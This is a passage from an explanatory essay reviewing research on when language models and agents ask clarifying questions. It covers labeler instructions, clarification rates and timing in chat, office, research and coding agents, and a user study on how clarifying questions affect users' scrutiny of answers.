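Human evaluators' preferred model stayed the same in all three pairs tested when only the evaluators had the missing context, but it changed in two pairs when the models had the context too. Model judges were more easily swayed, and switched from Gemini to GPT-4o once they had the context themselves. For people, the context mattered mostly because it changed what the models wrote. This is a reason to get the context from the user before answering, since a labeler can't recover it by reading more carefully afterwards.

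When the facts were available, human evaluators and model judges also based 5 to 7 percentage points fewer of their verdicts on surface qualities such as style. The human results come from 100 examples per pair and condition, and only one of the six gains in human agreement was statistically significant.

The guesses models make also suit some users better than others. A model judge rated how well GPT-4o's default replies suited different kinds of users, and the replies scored highest for Western, middle- or high-income, and young or middle-aged people. Human ratings matched the judge's fairly well on age but only weakly on income, so the income finding needs more support.

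### Newer models in chat and at work

All of these results come from models released before 2025. More recent measurements show that the answer depends heavily on the setting.

Chat models still tend to answer unclear questions directly. Su and Cardie put 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models released between 2023 and 2025. In almost every condition, over 95% of the replies contained an answer. Claude models asked for clarification most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often, although a passage about one person named Ben Stone doesn't show which Ben Stone the user meant.

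When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but they also flagged many clear ones. A model that acted on these judgments would ask a lot of needless clarifying questions. The models recognized much more ambiguity when judging questions than when answering them, but they may be worse at spotting missing information than that difference suggests.

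Agents that write long research reports behave similarly. The three tested in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tended to answer a broader or different question from the one the user had in mind, usually without indicating that anything was missing. Their many citations make the guess harder to notice. The study covers only agents whose search steps can be inspected, so commercial systems may behave differently.

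Some agents that carry out tasks have been more willing to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task lacked some information, though agents could complete some tasks without it.

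They also measured when an answer is most useful. In a separate experiment, they took tasks that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had made for *LHAW* by deleting information from complete instructions, and supplied the deleted information at a fixed point in the agent's work. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on tasks that involve using software tools.

| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
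|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |

An agent that is missing an input doesn't know which data to use, but it can often find the data by looking around. If the goal is missing, the agent doesn't know what to produce, and most of its work is wasted if it pursues the wrong one. In the office sessions, GPT-5.2 first asked for clarification 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway. By then, correcting the goal helped little in the tool-using tasks.

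This timing fits OpenAI's October 2025 advice that the assistant should look for missing information itself and ask only if it is still uncertain, but that could easily be a coincidence, since Claude asked even later and Anthropic wrote a different document. If models do follow such advice, Gulati and colleagues have found a problem that the Model Spec's examples don't show, which is that looking first makes sense when a file is missing but works poorly when the goal is missing.

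Results were similar for software projects. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test based on real freelance jobs from Upwork, nine leading models had to clarify incomplete client requests and then build the software. Clarification improved the results, but models still did worse than when given complete requirements. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask useful questions about coding tasks. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37% while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve results, partly because some answers added irrelevant information.

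Much of the pressure on coding models still comes from tests in which nobody can answer their questions. *RealSWE* (2026) points out that tests modeled on SWE-bench, a standard collection of programming tasks, give the agent one description and no further contact. An agent gains nothing by stopping to ask in such a test. In actual use, however, Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask during complex tasks more often than users interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on a study by the company.

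### Users like the questions and check less

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent experiment, contradicts the common argument that models should guess because questions annoy people. It also found a side effect that ratings alone would not show. In the experiment, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before answering. Each person got three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, for instance by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

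People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted more answers without changes.

| Answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while without them it picked the options at random. But people also accepted more answers that broke a requirement on the task sheet, which the better match doesn't explain. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. The assistant had followed their stated preference in the part it asked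 about, which probably made the rest of that part look right.

The experiment used prepared answers and paid participants to play a part, and its rate of two wrong answers in three is far higher than people usually encounter. The questions were also good, because the researchers had screened them, and they were easy to answer with a click. People might well react worse to an assistant that asked five open questions before saying anything useful.

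Labelers who judge only a clarifying question probably underrate it, since they never get the feeling of being understood that users reported. Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest having labelers take part in the whole exchange, but those labelers might overrate the question because they would check the final answer less carefully. The simulated labelers in their study avoided this problem by comparing each final answer with a known correct one, which isn't possible for a Valentine's card or a career plan.

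### Other explanations for the same behavior

Two tests of how often OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ask clarifying questions are not good evidence of the guidelines' effect. OpenAI's 2022 excerpt credited clarifying questions only for confusing requests, while Anthropic's instructions of the same year treated a reply that drew out useful information as equal to a direct attempt at help. The Claude models asked more than OpenAI's in Su and Cardie's chat test, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the office tasks. The tests differed, and both companies had changed their documents, their data and much else by then.

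OpenAI's own measurements have the same weakness. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rise suggests that training models to follow the Spec works, but newer models are better at following instructions of all kinds, and the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The post doesn't report results for clarifying questions separately, and its prompts don't cover agents.

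Several features of the training data could have led models to answer unclear requests directly, whatever the guidelines said. One is that labelers judged single replies. This explanation is convincing because it follows from how the comparisons work, and because changing that practice changed how often models asked clarifying questions. It is less convincing as the full explanation, since Anthropic's workers could answer the model's questions and its chat models still asked only about one time in twenty.

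A second possibility is that the guidelines had almost nothing to act on. OpenAI's labelers tagged 7.9% of the comparison prompts for InstructGPT's training as ambiguous, or about 2,600. Suppose the model asked a clarifying question in 5% of its replies to them, which is the highest rate Su and Cardie found in later models. A labeler who ranked four replies would have seen at least one question with a probability of

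1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

and one who ranked nine replies with a probability of about 0.37. Labelers would then have had a question to reward on some 490 to 970 ambiguous prompts out of about 33,000, or 1.5% to 3% of the total. The line on clarification could have been perfectly worded and faithfully followed and still have had little influence. Skipped prompts and discarded disagreements would have reduced the number further.

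Length is a third possible explanation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) found that verbosity was the most common source of disagreement between labelers, contributing to 38% of the sampled cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Labelers differed on how much detail they wanted, but earlier research had found that they tend to prefer longer replies overall. A clarifying question is usually one line, so labelers might prefer a full answer for its length, whether or not it matched what the user intended. None of these studies compared questions and answers of equal length, which would be a simple way to check.

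Labelers may also have paid little attention to the written instructions. Anthropic mostly relied on its workers' intuitions, and many of the people who compared Sparrow's replies had never worked with its rules. This is hard to test from outside because labelers who ignore a guideline can produce the same rankings as labelers who follow a vague one.

### Changing only the instructions

Sparrow gave fewer "I don't know" answers on the BBQ test after training on preferences and rules together, so the effect of the rules can't be separated from that of the preferences. A few other experiments better isolate the effect of one part of the labeling task by changing it and keeping the rest roughly the same.

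Better instructions can at least change what human labelers do. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images as well as text, revised its instructions after several pilot rounds. The rate at which all three labelers agreed on whether a reply was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75, though practice may account for some of the gain. Nobody trained a model on the labels from before and after the revision, and correctness is easier to define than the right response to an unclear request.

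The form of the answer affects the labels even when the instructions stay the same. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 items from Anthropic's data twice, once by scoring each reply from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two replies. The instructions were deliberately generic for both tasks. The students' scores implied the same preference as their direct choices only 60% of the time. The two tasks also produced disagreement on different items, with an overlap of about a quarter.

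Some of that inconsistency would probably have appeared even if the students had done the same task twice. Still, the result makes published guidelines harder to compare, because the projects used different rating forms as well as different instructions. OpenAI's labelers ranked replies, Meta's graded the strength of a preference, and NVIDIA's scored five qualities. A change in how labelers treated clarifying questions could have come from the form alone.

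*AIR* (2025) varied the guidelines, but its labelers were models. Its six scoring prompts ranged from no guidelines to basic scoring instructions to detailed criteria generated for each request. They also differed in whether the labeler saw one reply or two and whether it had to explain its score. The guidelines concerned the quality of replies in general. The design could fairly easily be adapted to unclear requests by giving one labeler OpenAI's "too confusing" line and another LAION's rule against answering when a second reading is possible.

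With human labelers, the first half of such an experiment would be small. If 40% of labelers preferred the clarifying question under one version of the instructions and 60% did under the other, about 100 independent judgments under each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The second half would take more work. It would require training two copies of a model, one on each set of labels, and counting how often each asks a clarifying question on unclear prompts and on clear ones. The clear prompts would show whether a model had also learned to ask unnecessary questions, such as "Of which country?" when the prompt asks for the capital of France.
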